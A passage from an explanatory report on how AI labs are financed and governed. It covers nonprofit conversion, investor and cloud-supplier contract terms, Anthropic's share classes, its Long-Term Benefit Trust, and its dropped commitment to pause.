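Weak demand from investors may be another reason to wait. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reports that OpenAI was seeking up to $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. In September it had wanted $30 billion at $1.4 trillion or more, but investors showed less interest than it expected. The lower valuation alone would reduce the Foundation's stake by about $34 billion, more than its $25 billion commitment. People who buy shares in the listing will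 have no say in appointing directors unless the Foundation agrees to change the rules.

### How a nonprofit lab can convert

Any nonprofit lab that later wants investors will have to negotiate as OpenAI did, on a smaller scale. The nonprofit usually moves its staff, code and contracts into a new company and receives cash or shares in return. It continues to exist as a charity, and its assets must still serve its charitable purpose.

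The lab must first value everything the charity owns, including software, data, equipment, any claim on future profits and the power to choose the board. A valuer who considers only the most likely outcome can badly underestimate a claim on future profits. In the bet described earlier, the nonprofit's claim above the cap had a 99% chance of paying nothing, yet was worth nine times the investor's stake on average. If the charity gives up control, the buyer should pay for that too, since buyers of whole companies routinely pay more than the market price of the shares.

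New investors can help set the price. Suppose they pay $60 million for 60% of the new company. The charity and the founders divide the other 40%, which is then worth $40 million. If the founders take 15% for their future work, the charity's 25% is worth $25 million, which is fair only if the assets it contributed are worth no more than that.

If the assets were really worth $35 million and the founders ran the charity, they may have received $10 million too much. Federal law taxes insiders 25% of such an excess, here $2.5 million, and 200% if they do not repay it in time.

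Cash payment lets the charity invest elsewhere and judge the company without a financial interest in it. But a young lab rarely has the cash, and a charity that sells early gives up any later growth. Shares solve both problems but leave the charity dependent on one company, so a mix of cash and shares is often better. The charity can also negotiate a right to sell some shares at each funding round.

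A lab should tell regulators about its plan to convert before investors set a deadline. The attorney general of the state where the charity is registered usually has authority over the deal, and the attorney general of the state where it operates may too, as California's did with OpenAI. They can compel large payments. When Blue Cross of California, a nonprofit health insurer, became a for-profit company in the 1990s, it had to give more than $3 billion to two new health foundations, after the state had rejected much smaller offers. A regulator that does not object to a conversion may still act later. California's agreement with OpenAI depends on the accuracy of the information the state received, and the attorney general kept the right to act if that information was inaccurate.

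The people who negotiate for the charity should have nothing to gain from the company. Directors who expect to receive shares, or jobs that pay in shares, should leave the decision to others, who need their own lawyer and valuer. A small lab may have no independent directors, because the founders and their friends fill the board. It would have to recruit some first, which can take months.

A founder who suspects the lab will eventually need investors can settle much of a later conversion while the assets are still worth little. The nonprofit can set up a company early, keep the shares that elect its board, and write down what the nonprofit will receive if anyone raises the caps on investors' returns or ends its control. It could, for example, require a vote of the directors who have no financial stake and guarantee itself a minimum percentage of the shares. Investors who dislike those terms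 can refuse them at the start, before the lab has spent their money or come to depend on more of it.

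## Negotiating terms with investors and compute suppliers

A founder can give away much of the lab's freedom in its contracts, even with a careful charter. An investor with no voting rights may decide when the lab receives its next payment, and a supplier may hold a licence to everything the lab builds.

These contracts are usually private, but Anthropic filed several with its S-1, with prices and revenue targets blacked out. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) used its legal powers to obtain documents about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. Its staff report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), describes the terms but does not assess whether anyone broke the law.

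### Terms that come with the money

A board seat gives an investor a vote on the budget and on who runs the lab, though the director in that seat owes a duty to the company. An observer attends meetings and reads the board papers but has no vote and usually no such duty. Microsoft became an observer on OpenAI's board after the crisis of November 2023 and left in July 2024, while competition authorities were examining the partnership. The FTC notes that Microsoft still expected to receive information from OpenAI afterwards, so it lost less by leaving than it might seem.

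Venture investors usually buy preferred shares, a class that gets paid before ordinary shares if the company is sold. Holders of preferred shares can normally vote as a class to veto a merger, a change to the charter or the issue of shares that rank above their own. Suppose a lab sells 20% of itself for $10 million, and one fund buys $6 million of that. The fund owns only 12% of the lab but 60% of the preferred shares, so it can block a sale alone. It may also be able to block an amendment that strengthens the lab's mission, which is a good reason to write the mission clauses before the first round.

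Information rights entitle an investor to regular accounts and forecasts, which can reveal a great deal to an investor that is also a supplier and perhaps a competitor. According to the FTC, one cloud company saw its partner's weekly revenue trends and described the partnership as a "crystal ball" for predicting what infrastructure AI would need. At least one supplier also got advance notice of important decisions, which gives a supplier time to object even if it has no veto.

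A convertible note is a loan that can turn into shares. If a $100 million note converts at a 20% discount to a $10 share price, the holder gets 12.5 million shares, worth $125 million. Until the note converts, the holder is a creditor and gets paid before shareholders if the lab fails.

Amazon put $8 billion into Anthropic through convertible notes between 2023 and 2025. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that $6.2 billion of this stayed as debt because converting it would have taken Amazon above a 12% ownership cap. The cap is weak protection for Anthropic because Amazon can waive it, and it doesn't limit Amazon's profit. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Amazon valued its notes at $146.2 billion at the end of September 2026.

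Investors can also pay in stages. Google's agreement lets Anthropic request up to $20 billion more by December 2030, but Google can defer money tied to a revenue target if Anthropic misses that target. Anthropic blacked out the targets, among other details, but says it has always exceeded them.

Staged payments can make it expensive for a lab to be cautious. Suppose a lab will receive $5 billion once its yearly revenue reaches $20 billion. If it delays a model for four months of testing and earns $19 billion that year instead of $20 billion, the delay has cost it $1 billion in sales and held up the $5 billion in funding.

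### Terms that come with the chips

A lab may agree to make one supplier its preferred cloud, with first claim on its new work or product launches. At least one of the partnerships that the FTC studied required the lab to keep the models on its partner's cloud as good as those it sold directly, so it could not release a better model to its own customers first. Such a term could also complicate a cautious release, such as a trial of a new model with a few customers whom the lab could watch closely.

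Minimum spending means that the lab pays for an agreed amount of compute even if it uses less:

payment = whichever is larger, the actual usage or the minimum

A lab that commits to buying $10 billion of compute but uses only $7 billion of it still pays $10 billion, or $1.43 for each dollar's worth used. Anthropic's minimum commitment to Amazon averages $11 billion a year. If it stopped using Amazon's chips for three months to investigate a dangerous model, it would still owe about $2.75 billion for that period unless it made up the usage later. Zinner reports that Anthropic can end its contracts with Amazon, Google and Microsoft only if the supplier seriously breaches them and does not fix the breach.

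A licence lets the investor use the lab's models in its own products, and sometimes study how the lab built them. It also makes the lab easier to replace. During OpenAI's 2023 crisis, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the company could carry on the work if OpenAI disappeared: "we have the compute, we have the data, we have everything". The FTC found that one supplier planned to train its own models on its partner's outputs. A lab that limits who may use a dangerous model should require its licensees to follow the same limits.

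A revenue share gives the investor a percentage of sales, whether or not the lab makes a profit. If a lab sells $10 billion of services and has $3 billion left after its other costs, a 20% revenue share takes $2 billion, or two-thirds of the profit. A cap on total payments helps because the lab stops paying once it reaches the cap.

A right of first refusal lets a supplier match a rival's offer and take the contract. The lab pays no more than the rival would have charged, but it may get fewer offers, because preparing a bid for a large data centre is expensive and a rival has little reason to do it if the incumbent can copy the price. An investor with the same right over a sale of the whole lab can discourage other buyers in the same way.

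### Why suppliers invest

A cloud company that invests in a lab gains a very large customer, and much of its investment returns to it as payment for computing. FTC staff call this "circular spending". The FTC found that one supplier listed the chance of a large cloud commitment first among its reasons for its partnership. At least one company had said publicly that separate teams handled its investments and its cloud contracts, but internal documents suggest that several companies saw the two as linked.

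The supplier also keeps the chips. One supplier told its managers that if the lab ran out of money, the supplier could recover its building costs by renting the equipment to others or using it itself. This argument is good when one lab fails and compute is scarce, but much weaker if demand for AI falls everywhere, because every supplier would then be looking for new customers at once.

Cloud companies have other reasons to invest. One saw its investment as a "bridge" until its own models could compete. Suppliers that design chips want a leading lab to test them, and one wanted to keep a major developer from training only on a competitor's hardware. Cloud companies also resell the labs' models. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026), cloud marketplaces brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023.

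If the lab succeeds, a supplier's shares in it can be worth far more than the cloud contract. Amazon had invested $18 billion in Anthropic by June 2026, and Cape Fear Advisors report that Amazon valued its whole position at $238.7 billion three months later, a gain of about $220 billion on paper. Anthropic has promised to spend $110 billion with Amazon over ten years. Even at a 30% profit margin, that contract would earn Amazon $33 billion.

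### A circular deal worked through

Suppose a supplier pays $10 billion for shares in a lab. In return, the lab promises to buy compute that would cost $30 billion at market prices, and to pay 10% above the market for it:

what the lab gains = investment − premium × market value of the compute

$10 billion − 0.10 × $30 billion = $7 billion

The premium costs $3 billion, nearly a third of the investment. If the shares are 10% of the company, the announced valuation will be $100 billion, but the price net of the premium implies $70 billion. A pension fund that offered $8 billion for the same shares, with no cloud contract, would leave the lab $1 billion better off, as long as the lab could rent the chips elsewhere. Spreading the premium over five years reduces its present value to about $2.4 billion at 8% interest.

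The deal looks very good for the supplier if all goes well. If providing the compute costs the supplier 70% of the market price, it spends $21 billion and receives $33 billion. The $12 billion difference repays its investment with $2 billion to spare, and it keeps its shares.

But the lab must get the other $23 billion from customers or new investors. If it fails after using a third of the compute, it will have paid $11 billion for compute that cost the supplier $7 billion to provide. The supplier will have recovered only $4 billion of its $10 billion and will need new customers for the chips.

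In practice, labs that partner with cloud companies may pay less than the market price. The FTC found that some labs got much larger discounts than cloud companies advertise, though its staff could not compare them with other large customers' private discounts. With a 10% discount instead of the premium, the same $10 billion investment would be worth $13 billion to the lab. A founder can tell whether an offer includes a discount or a premium only by getting a written quote for the same capacity from a supplier that is not investing.

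### Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft began with strong rights over OpenAI and has given up many of them. It became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider in 2019 and then built the lab one of the five largest publicly known supercomputers. By October 2024, Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion. In January 2025, the companies replaced Microsoft's exclusivity with a right of first refusal on new computing capacity. Microsoft gave up that right in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured and promised to buy an additional $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

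Early in 2026, Amazon said it planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI as part of a wider cloud deal. Directions on Microsoft (2026) reports that Microsoft hinted at a dispute but took no legal action. In April, Microsoft and OpenAI amended their contract again. OpenAI says it can now sell all its products through any cloud, although they will normally launch first on Microsoft's. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology lasts until 2032 but is no longer exclusive.

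In exchange, Microsoft no longer has to share revenue from the OpenAI products it resells, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026). OpenAI must still pay Microsoft a share of its own revenue until 2030, up to a fixed total.

OpenAI also lost a term that had protected its mission. Under the original deal, Microsoft's licence did not cover artificial general intelligence (AGI), and OpenAI's nonprofit board would decide when the company had built it. The board could have withheld OpenAI's most powerful technology from Microsoft. The 2025 agreement extended the licence to models built after AGI, and the 2026 amendment made the revenue share independent of technical progress. The original clause was always hard to use, because nobody agreed on what AGI meant and Microsoft had a multibillion-dollar incentive to dispute the board's decision.

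### Amazon, Google and Anthropic

Anthropic has taken money from two competing cloud companies since 2023, which has helped it avoid an exclusive deal. Both hold shares without ordinary voting rights. In April 2026, Amazon agreed to invest $5 billion immediately and up to $20 billion later, while Anthropic promised to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud. The Next Web's *Amazon puts up to $25 billion more into Anthropic* reports that the deal ties Anthropic to several generations of Amazon's Trainium chips.

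Amazon had invested another $5 billion by the end of June, which leaves $15 billion. Zinner writes that the remainder becomes available in steps of $5 billion as Anthropic meets targets for computing capacity. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, interpreted Amazon's quarterly report to mean that the money depends on Amazon itself delivering the capacity. If that is right, Amazon could also pay out its investment late if it fell behind on its data centres.

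Nolan (2026) reported that Google committed to invest up to $40 billion in Anthropic that spring, with only $10 billion provided immediately. Google bought about $10 billion more of Anthropic's shares in November, and the contract allows that purchase to reduce the $20 billion still available on request by up to half.

The table gives the disclosed terms of the main deals. The spending promises are minimums, except for OpenAI's.

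| Investor and lab | Money from the investor | What the lab promised |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion by October 2024 | $250 billion of cloud spending, a revenue share until 2030 and a licence until 2032 |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $18 billion by June 2026, with up to $15 billion to come | $110 billion of cloud spending by April 2036 |
| Google and Anthropic | About $20 billion in 2026, on top of earlier investments | $121.3 billion of cloud spending by 2033 |
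| Microsoft and Anthropic | Up to $5 billion, agreed in 2025 | $44.9 billion of cloud spending by May 2033 |
| Nvidia and OpenAI | $30 billion, agreed in 2026 | Large-scale use of Nvidia's systems |
| Nvidia and Anthropic | Up to $10 billion, agreed in 2025 | Use of Nvidia's chips through Microsoft's cloud |

### Nvidia's investments

Nvidia sells chips to nearly every cloud company, so it can profit from a lab's growth without its own cloud contract. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* reports that when Nvidia agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, Anthropic promised to buy $30 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft. Microsoft would provide that capacity on Nvidia's chips, so part of the money would reach Nvidia.

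In September 2025, Nvidia and OpenAI signed a letter of intent for Nvidia to invest up to $100 billion in stages as OpenAI installed ten gigawatts of Nvidia's systems. They never signed a binding contract. Nvidia instead invested $30 billion in OpenAI's funding round early in 2026, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the full $100 billion was probably no longer on offer. A lab that had signed data-centre leases expecting the full amount would have been $70 billion short.

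### DeepMind and Inflection

A lab can also get compute by selling itself. Google bought DeepMind, a London company with about 75 staff, in January 2014 for a reported £400 million. The sale gave DeepMind more chips and money than any independent start-up could have got at the time. In 2019 DeepMind lost £477 million, and Google's parent company wrote off £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debts.

DeepMind's founders had asked for safeguards, including an ethics board and a ban on military use of their technology. They then spent years negotiating for a separate legal structure, similar to a nonprofit's, arguing that no single company should control very powerful AI. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had ended the talks without agreeing. Two years later Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory. The founders had little to bargain with once Google owned all the shares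 and paid all the bills, so they needed to insist on independence before the sale.

Mustafa Suleyman, one of DeepMind's founders, co-founded Inflection AI in 2022. Inflection, a public benefit corporation, raised about $1.5 billion from investors including Microsoft and Nvidia. In March 2024 Suleyman, his co-founder Karén Simonyan and most of the 70 or so staff moved to Microsoft. Microsoft reportedly paid Inflection about $650 million, of which about $30 million was for a promise not to sue over the hiring and the rest was for a licence to its models. Inflection's investors got back a little more than they had put in, and the remaining company turned to selling AI to businesses.

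Microsoft had a stake in Inflection but never took over the company, so the rules on how a benefit corporation's directors should weigh a takeover barely applied. A charter binds the company but doesn't stop its employees from leaving. An investor can promise in its contract not to recruit the lab's staff for some years, though California restricts such promises and the lab's board can waive them in exchange for payment, as Inflection's apparently did.

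### Ways to loosen the strings

A lab with several suppliers can move new work to whichever offers better terms. Anthropic sells its models on all three of the largest clouds and has also rented chips from SpaceX, but Amazon remains its main cloud and training partner. Spreading the work reduces volume discounts and means running the same systems in several places. If every supplier requires a minimum spend, the lab also has less freedom to move work, since Anthropic, for example, would gain little by moving work from Google to Amazon if it had to pay Google anyway.

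The contracts with SpaceX are easier to leave. After short initial periods that end in early 2027, either side can cancel on 90 days' notice, according to Zinner. But SpaceX owns a competing lab, and it could withdraw capacity worth about $3.1 billion a month on the same notice. Renting for short periods also costs more, which helped turn Anthropic's second-quarter operating profit of $974 million into its third-quarter loss, as Rijo reports.

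Using chips from more than one maker protects a lab against a single supplier's prices, but engineers have to adapt and test its software for each type. If a lab rents 500 GPUs for $17.5 million a year, hiring five extra engineers at $300,000 each would add nearly 9% to that cost, which is probably more than the lab would save. The cost of the same work would be a tiny fraction of a budget in the billions.

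Customers pay without asking for board seats or vetoes. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost about twice its revenue in the first half of 2025 and 55% of its revenue a year later, so Anthropic now depends much less on investors to cover its daily costs. But customers can leave quickly, and a lab that depends on sales will feel pressure to build what customers will buy. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue also comes through marketplaces that its suppliers run.

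Lenders get no votes as long as the lab keeps paying. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes a reported $36 billion debt deal in which a separate company buys Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. Broadcom, which leases equipment to Anthropic, will accept up to $42 billion of notes instead of cash rent. The notes carry 9% interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during a breach (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). Anthropic adds the interest to the debt every quarter, so $1 billion of rent would grow over five years to $1.56 billion at 9% or $1.90 billion at 13%. A lender can also end up with the company if the borrower runs short of cash, as MPower's shareholders learned.

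Raising money in smaller rounds gives each investor less bargaining power, and the lab sells less of itself if its value rises. A lab that raises $6 billion at a valuation of $30 billion, including the new money, sells 20% of itself. If it raises $2 billion at that valuation, $2 billion at $45 billion and $2 billion at $60 billion, it sells about 14%. But if its value falls to $15 billion after the first round, it sells 30% to raise the same amount, and investors who see that it needs cash will ask for more rights. A lab should not sign a five-year compute contract that it can pay for only if later rounds succeed.

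Some investors, such as pension funds, will accept few rights beyond a share of the profits, but they may pay less for the shares and don't supply chips. An investor without votes may still have significant influence. Cape Fear Advisors point out that Anthropic's prospectus leaves Amazon and Google out of its lists of main holders and related parties because those lists count only voting shares.

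Suppliers can reasonably argue that their terms compensate them fairly for risk. They build data centres years ahead for customers that were recently losing money, using chips that lose value quickly, and a guaranteed minimum helps them borrow for construction. Microsoft also backed OpenAI when donors would not provide nearly enough money. This argument justifies minimum spending commitments, interest and a good price for shares. It is much weaker for exclusivity, advance notice of board decisions or the use of a lab's outputs to train a competing model, because none of these repays the supplier if the lab fails.

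A founder can concede on financial terms while resisting terms that affect what the lab builds or when it releases its models. One useful clause would extend the deadline for any revenue target if the board delays a model for safety reasons. The investor will probably want a limit on extensions, perhaps six months a year, and evidence that the delay was really about safety. A lab could reasonably accept a slightly lower share price in exchange for this clause, but it should ask for the clause before it needs the money.

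## Keeping control of the mission after investors buy in

Careful contracts won't protect a lab's mission if investors later win enough votes to replace the directors who negotiated them. Founders have several ways to sell a claim on the profits without giving buyers those votes, and Anthropic combined most of them when it listed in November 2026.

### Ways to separate votes from money

Non-voting shares are the simplest way to keep control, because a company can sell any number of them without changing who is in charge. They help the mission only if the people already in charge care about it.

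A company can also give its founders extra votes. If the founders own 10% of the stock and each of their shares carries ten votes instead of one, they have 100 votes for every 90 held by others, or 53% of the total. They can lose this majority as the company sells new shares. If their stake falls to 7%, they have only 43% of the votes.

Investors often accept such terms. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Since 1980, technology companies with several classes have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class have trailed by 2.4 points. The extra votes probably did not cause the difference, because founders of the most promising companies are in the best position to demand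 such votes.

A golden share is a single share with a special power, such as a veto over a sale or a right to appoint directors. Governments have often kept one after selling a state-owned company. In 2025 the US government took a golden share in US Steel as a condition of its sale to Japan's Nippon Steel, and within months it got the company to keep supplying a plant in Illinois by threatening to use the share. The holder of a golden share needs no financial stake. If the holder is a government, its reasons for using the share may change after an election.

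A trust can hold a share like this instead. In an ordinary trust, the beneficiaries can sue trustees who neglect them. A purpose trust serves an aim rather than named people, so its founding document has to specify who can sue the trustees. In 2022 the family that owned the clothing company Patagonia gave all its voting stock, 2% of the total, to a purpose trust and the other 98% to a nonprofit. Patagonia had no outside investors to persuade, so its example is little help to a lab that needs to raise billions of dollars.

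Founders can also require a large majority to amend the charter. If an amendment needs 85% of the votes, holders of just over 15% can block it. But this also makes a poorly drafted safety rule as hard to change as a good one.

These arrangements all leave enforcement to people connected with the company. Under OpenAI's agreements with two attorneys general, officials outside the company can act. In *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Ellen Aprill judges the settlement stronger than earlier proposals but worries about the overlap between the foundation's board and the company's, saying "It's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

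### Anthropic's five classes of stock

In its registration statement, Anthropic calls its structure "novel". It has five classes of common stock, two of which consist of one share each.

| Class | Who holds it | Vote | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share, up to 49.9% of general votes in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires one | Yes |
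| F | A company belonging to the seven founders (one share) | 50.1% of general votes | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |

Issuing more stock cannot dilute the Class F share, a protection the founders needed because they own so little of the company. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* put Dario Amodei's stake at about 2%, one of the smallest in recent decades for a founder and chief executive taking a company public. According to Lichtenberg, each founder has about 240 million Class A shares. The company has roughly 17 billion shares, so the seven founders together own about 10%. Shares with ten votes each would have given them a bare majority of the votes, which they would have lost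 once they sold or gave away much stock.

The founders vote the Class F share as a group, and a majority of them decides how. Four founders who together own less than 6% of the company can therefore decide most shareholder votes.

### What the owner of every Class A share could decide

An investor who bought every Class A share, including the founders' own, would spend hundreds of billions of dollars and still lose any general vote by 50.1% to 49.9% if the founders voted the other way.

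The investor could not elect any director against the founders' wishes, because the trust fills four of the seven seats and the Class F share controls the other three. The investor could not force a merger either, because Delaware law normally requires the board to approve one before shareholders vote. Anthropic warns Class A holders in its filing that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote.

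The investor would have some protection. Delaware gives each class of stock a separate vote on charter changes that would harm its rights, so the investor could block an amendment that cut dividends on Class A shares alone. As a shareholder, the investor could also ask to inspect company records and could sue the directors for neglecting their balancing duty.

A disagreement among the founders would give an investor who owned all the Class A shares much more power. Popular AI (2026) explains in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that if most of the remaining founders cannot agree, the Class F share generally votes in the same proportions as Class A. The investor would then control all the general votes. If public shareholders owned Class A instead and split 60 to 40, the Class F votes would split the same way, and the public shareholders would decide the result.

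The Class F share disappears once the group has included fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. Class A holders would then elect the three directors whom the trust does not choose. They would have to wait to elect all three, because the board would by then be divided into three groups with staggered three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Staggered terms slow a hostile takeover, but they also make directors less responsive to shareholders with a reasonable complaint.

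The trust's share has no expiry date, so its influence should grow when the founders leave. Mowshowitz expects the founders to run Anthropic as long as enough of them stay, and the trust to run it afterwards. The filing also covers the possibility that someone else acquires the Class T share. KSL reports that directors would still have to follow the charter's public-benefit provisions. However, the new holder would presumably choose directors who interpret those provisions differently.

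### What the trust can do

Anthropic's trustees advise the company, choose four directors and can remove them. According to Popular AI, the filing expressly denies the trustees authority over daily management or strategy. To dismiss the chief executive, they would need their four directors to vote for it, and might first have to replace any who refused.

The trust also receives advance notice of certain decisions. According to loops, under the charter in force before the listing, these included transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else and transferring a majority of the shares. Notice gives the trustees time to object through their directors, but they have no veto of their own.

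It is less clear who can stop Anthropic from releasing a dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, of the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen any explicit requirement that managers defer to the board on such a decision. The board has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. At OpenAI, the chief executive normally decides whether a model is safe enough to release, but the nonprofit's safety committee has written authority to halt the release. Anthropic could settle the question by giving its own committee the same power. Gadinis (2026) writes more generally that Anthropic's mission "needs machinery".

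The public cannot sue the trustees for neglecting the mission, even though the trust exists for humanity's benefit. The forum post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* quotes the trust's designers as saying that the company can enforce the trust agreement, and so can groups of stockholders who have owned a large enough stake for long enough. Some of those stockholders may care about the mission, but most will have bought their shares to make money.

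### Who can overrule the trust

*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by people who helped design the trust, describes three ways to change the trust's powers. The trustees and stockholders could agree on a change. The trustees and directors could also agree on one, but only until the trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board. As a "failsafe", a large enough majority of stockholders could act without the trustees' consent, and the required majority would grow over time.

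The failsafe worried critics because Anthropic did not publish the trust agreement. If it required a two-thirds vote, a few big investors and the founders might be able to remove the trust's powers whenever it opposed them, while a 95% requirement would make that almost impossible. In early October 2026, loops found nothing in the company's charter that let other shareholders overrule the trust. Converting the trust's special share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent and large majorities of several share classes. Any override therefore had to be in the trust agreement. On 22 October, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal report, still described the trust's terms as undisclosed.

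Rijo reports that Anthropic published the trust and founder agreements four days later, as exhibits 99.1 and 99.2 to its filing. Buyers had a little over three weeks to study them before trading began.

If Mowshowitz is right that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust, the employees' votes would come from Class E, which the founders cannot hold. Requiring the staff's agreement is a safeguard against a founder they distrust, but a much weaker one against a popular founder. In OpenAI's 2023 crisis, about 91% of the staff threatened to leave unless the board resigned, so even a rule requiring 90% of employees to support an override would not have protected the board.

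Employees also have money at stake. A trust that delayed a profitable model would probably lower the value of their shares, and an override would let them vote on it. Anthropic's staff may care more about safety than most people with as much money at stake, since many joined because of the mission. But Rijo notes that employees lose their Class E stock if they join a rival, so anyone who leaves for another lab in protest gives up a vote.

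The founders cannot change the company's legal form by themselves either. The Class F share would supply the majority vote needed to end benefit-corporation status, but the board must approve the change first, and the trust's directors can refuse as long as they do their job.

### The argument over the trustees

Anthropic argues for the trust by pointing to a weakness of the benefit corporation, whose directors answer only to shareholders. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says the company wants its directors to have the accountability and incentives to balance profit against the public good in decisions whose consequences "reach far beyond Anthropic". The trustees have no financial interest in the company, and they choose most of the board, which gives them far more power than an advisory ethics panel.

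The trust has five seats, and trustees serve one-year terms. When the national security expert Richard Fontaine joined, Anthropic said that existing trustees select new ones in consultation with the company. The founders also helped choose the first trustees, which Frazier thinks could either preserve the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence. He calls the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

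Trustees may have other reasons to please the company. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court judge, left the trust in August 2026 to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. There is no evidence that the prospect of a job influenced his actions as a trustee. But a trustee who hopes for a senior post, which usually comes with stock, has a financial interest that a ban on owning shares does not remove. Anthropic could fix this by barring trustees from working for the company for two or three years after they leave the trust.

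None of the four trustees in October 2026 had made a career in AI safety, although Anthropic's filing lists it first among the kinds of expertise that trustees are meant to have. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who chairs the trust, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, and Fontaine runs a national security think tank. Ben Bernanke led the US Federal Reserve through the 2008 financial crisis. Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist, helped discover that the universe's expansion is speeding up. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

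The trust used to have such an expert in Paul Christiano, a leading AI safety researcher. He was one of its first trustees and left in 2024 to work for the US government. In September 2026 he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, and he attends OpenAI's company board meetings but cannot vote.

If Anthropic's managers tell the trust that a new model is safe, at least one trustee should be able to question the tests without relying on those managers to explain them. The vacant fifth seat is an obvious place for that person. The other four seats can reasonably go to people without technical expertise, because trustees choose directors and do not inspect models. Bernanke, for example, probably knows more than most AI researchers about when an institution should resist political or commercial pressure.

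The trust has impressive members, but it has been slow to fill a vacant board seat. Jay Kreps, a director the trust had elected, resigned in May 2026, and the trust had not replaced him by early October. That left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by shareholders, with Dario Amodei, as chief executive, normally able to break a tie. For months, the trust therefore had the right to a majority but did not use it. It may have been searching carefully for a good candidate, but it could have appointed someone temporarily.

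### The commitment to pause

In 2023 Anthropic adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy, promising to stop training more capable models if its safety measures fell behind. It later dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. *The Trust*, an anonymous blog post, dates the change to 24 February 2026.

Anthropic's main reason was competition. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told Time that stopping would not help anyone if rivals pushed ahead. Mowshowitz reads the October filing as making much the same argument. Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company, but it believes that slowing down will only do good if the whole industry does it. *The Trust* adds that a fixed limit gives a company a reason to misreport how close it is to that limit.

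The competition argument is strongest when several labs are almost equal, because a pause by one would delay dangerous models by only a few months. It is weaker for the leading lab, whose rivals may be racing partly because of what it has just released. A public pause might also persuade governments or competitors to take a danger seriously. Anthropic already had strong competitors when it made its original promise, so critics can fairly ask what it had learned since then that justified breaking it.

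On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement accused Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI while warning the world against it. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that the organisers cited the February decision. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

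Anthropic's own filing gives some support to the accusation of racing. Mowshowitz summarises the company's core business plan as getting AI to improve AI, and reports its claim that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. The signers included both safety researchers and people who want AI development to go faster, so the number of signatures is better evidence of distrust than of agreement about what Anthropic should do. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) takes a more mixed view. He credits the company with bold decisions that involved some sacrifice and with a relatively strong safety culture, though he still considers that culture inadequate.

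None of this settles whether the trust works. The change to the pause commitment would have looked the same from outside whether a powerful trust had agreed that the commitment was a mistake or a powerless one had been unable to stop it from being changed. Anthropic's policy called for the board to approve changes after consulting the trust, but the public does not know what the trustees advised. The directors appointed by the trust were also not yet a majority of the board. *The Trust* dates their majority to Narasimhan's appointment on 14 April, and Kreps resigned the following month.

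The case is more informative about promises a company makes to itself. Anthropic's managers and board could rewrite the scaling policy without asking shareholders, customers or the state. If the commitment to pause had been in the charter, changing it would have required a shareholder vote and a public filing. The founders could have won that vote after the listing, but they would have had to defend the change before making it.

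A disagreement with the chief executive would be a better test of the trust. If its directors delayed a model that managers wanted to sell, or the trustees removed a director and explained why, outsiders would learn whether the founders and staff were willing to override the decision. A long period without such a dispute would be hard to interpret, because managers might already be behaving as the trustees want.

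Anthropic could make the trust easier to judge by publishing the trust's advice on major decisions, perhaps after a delay. It has taken a small step in this direction with its *Public Benefit Report* (2026), which it plans to publish every year, twice as often as Delaware requires. The report ends with a few pages of commentary from the trustees. Anthropic chose the goals and graded its own progress towards them, so the commentary would be more useful if it recorded where the trustees disagreed with the company.

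### Giving the money away

Each of Anthropic's founders has pledged to give away 80% of their stock. At the offering price of $83, a founder's 240 million shares were worth about $19.9 billion. Under the pledge, the founder would give away $15.9 billion of that and keep $4 billion. Together, the seven founders would give away roughly $112 billion.

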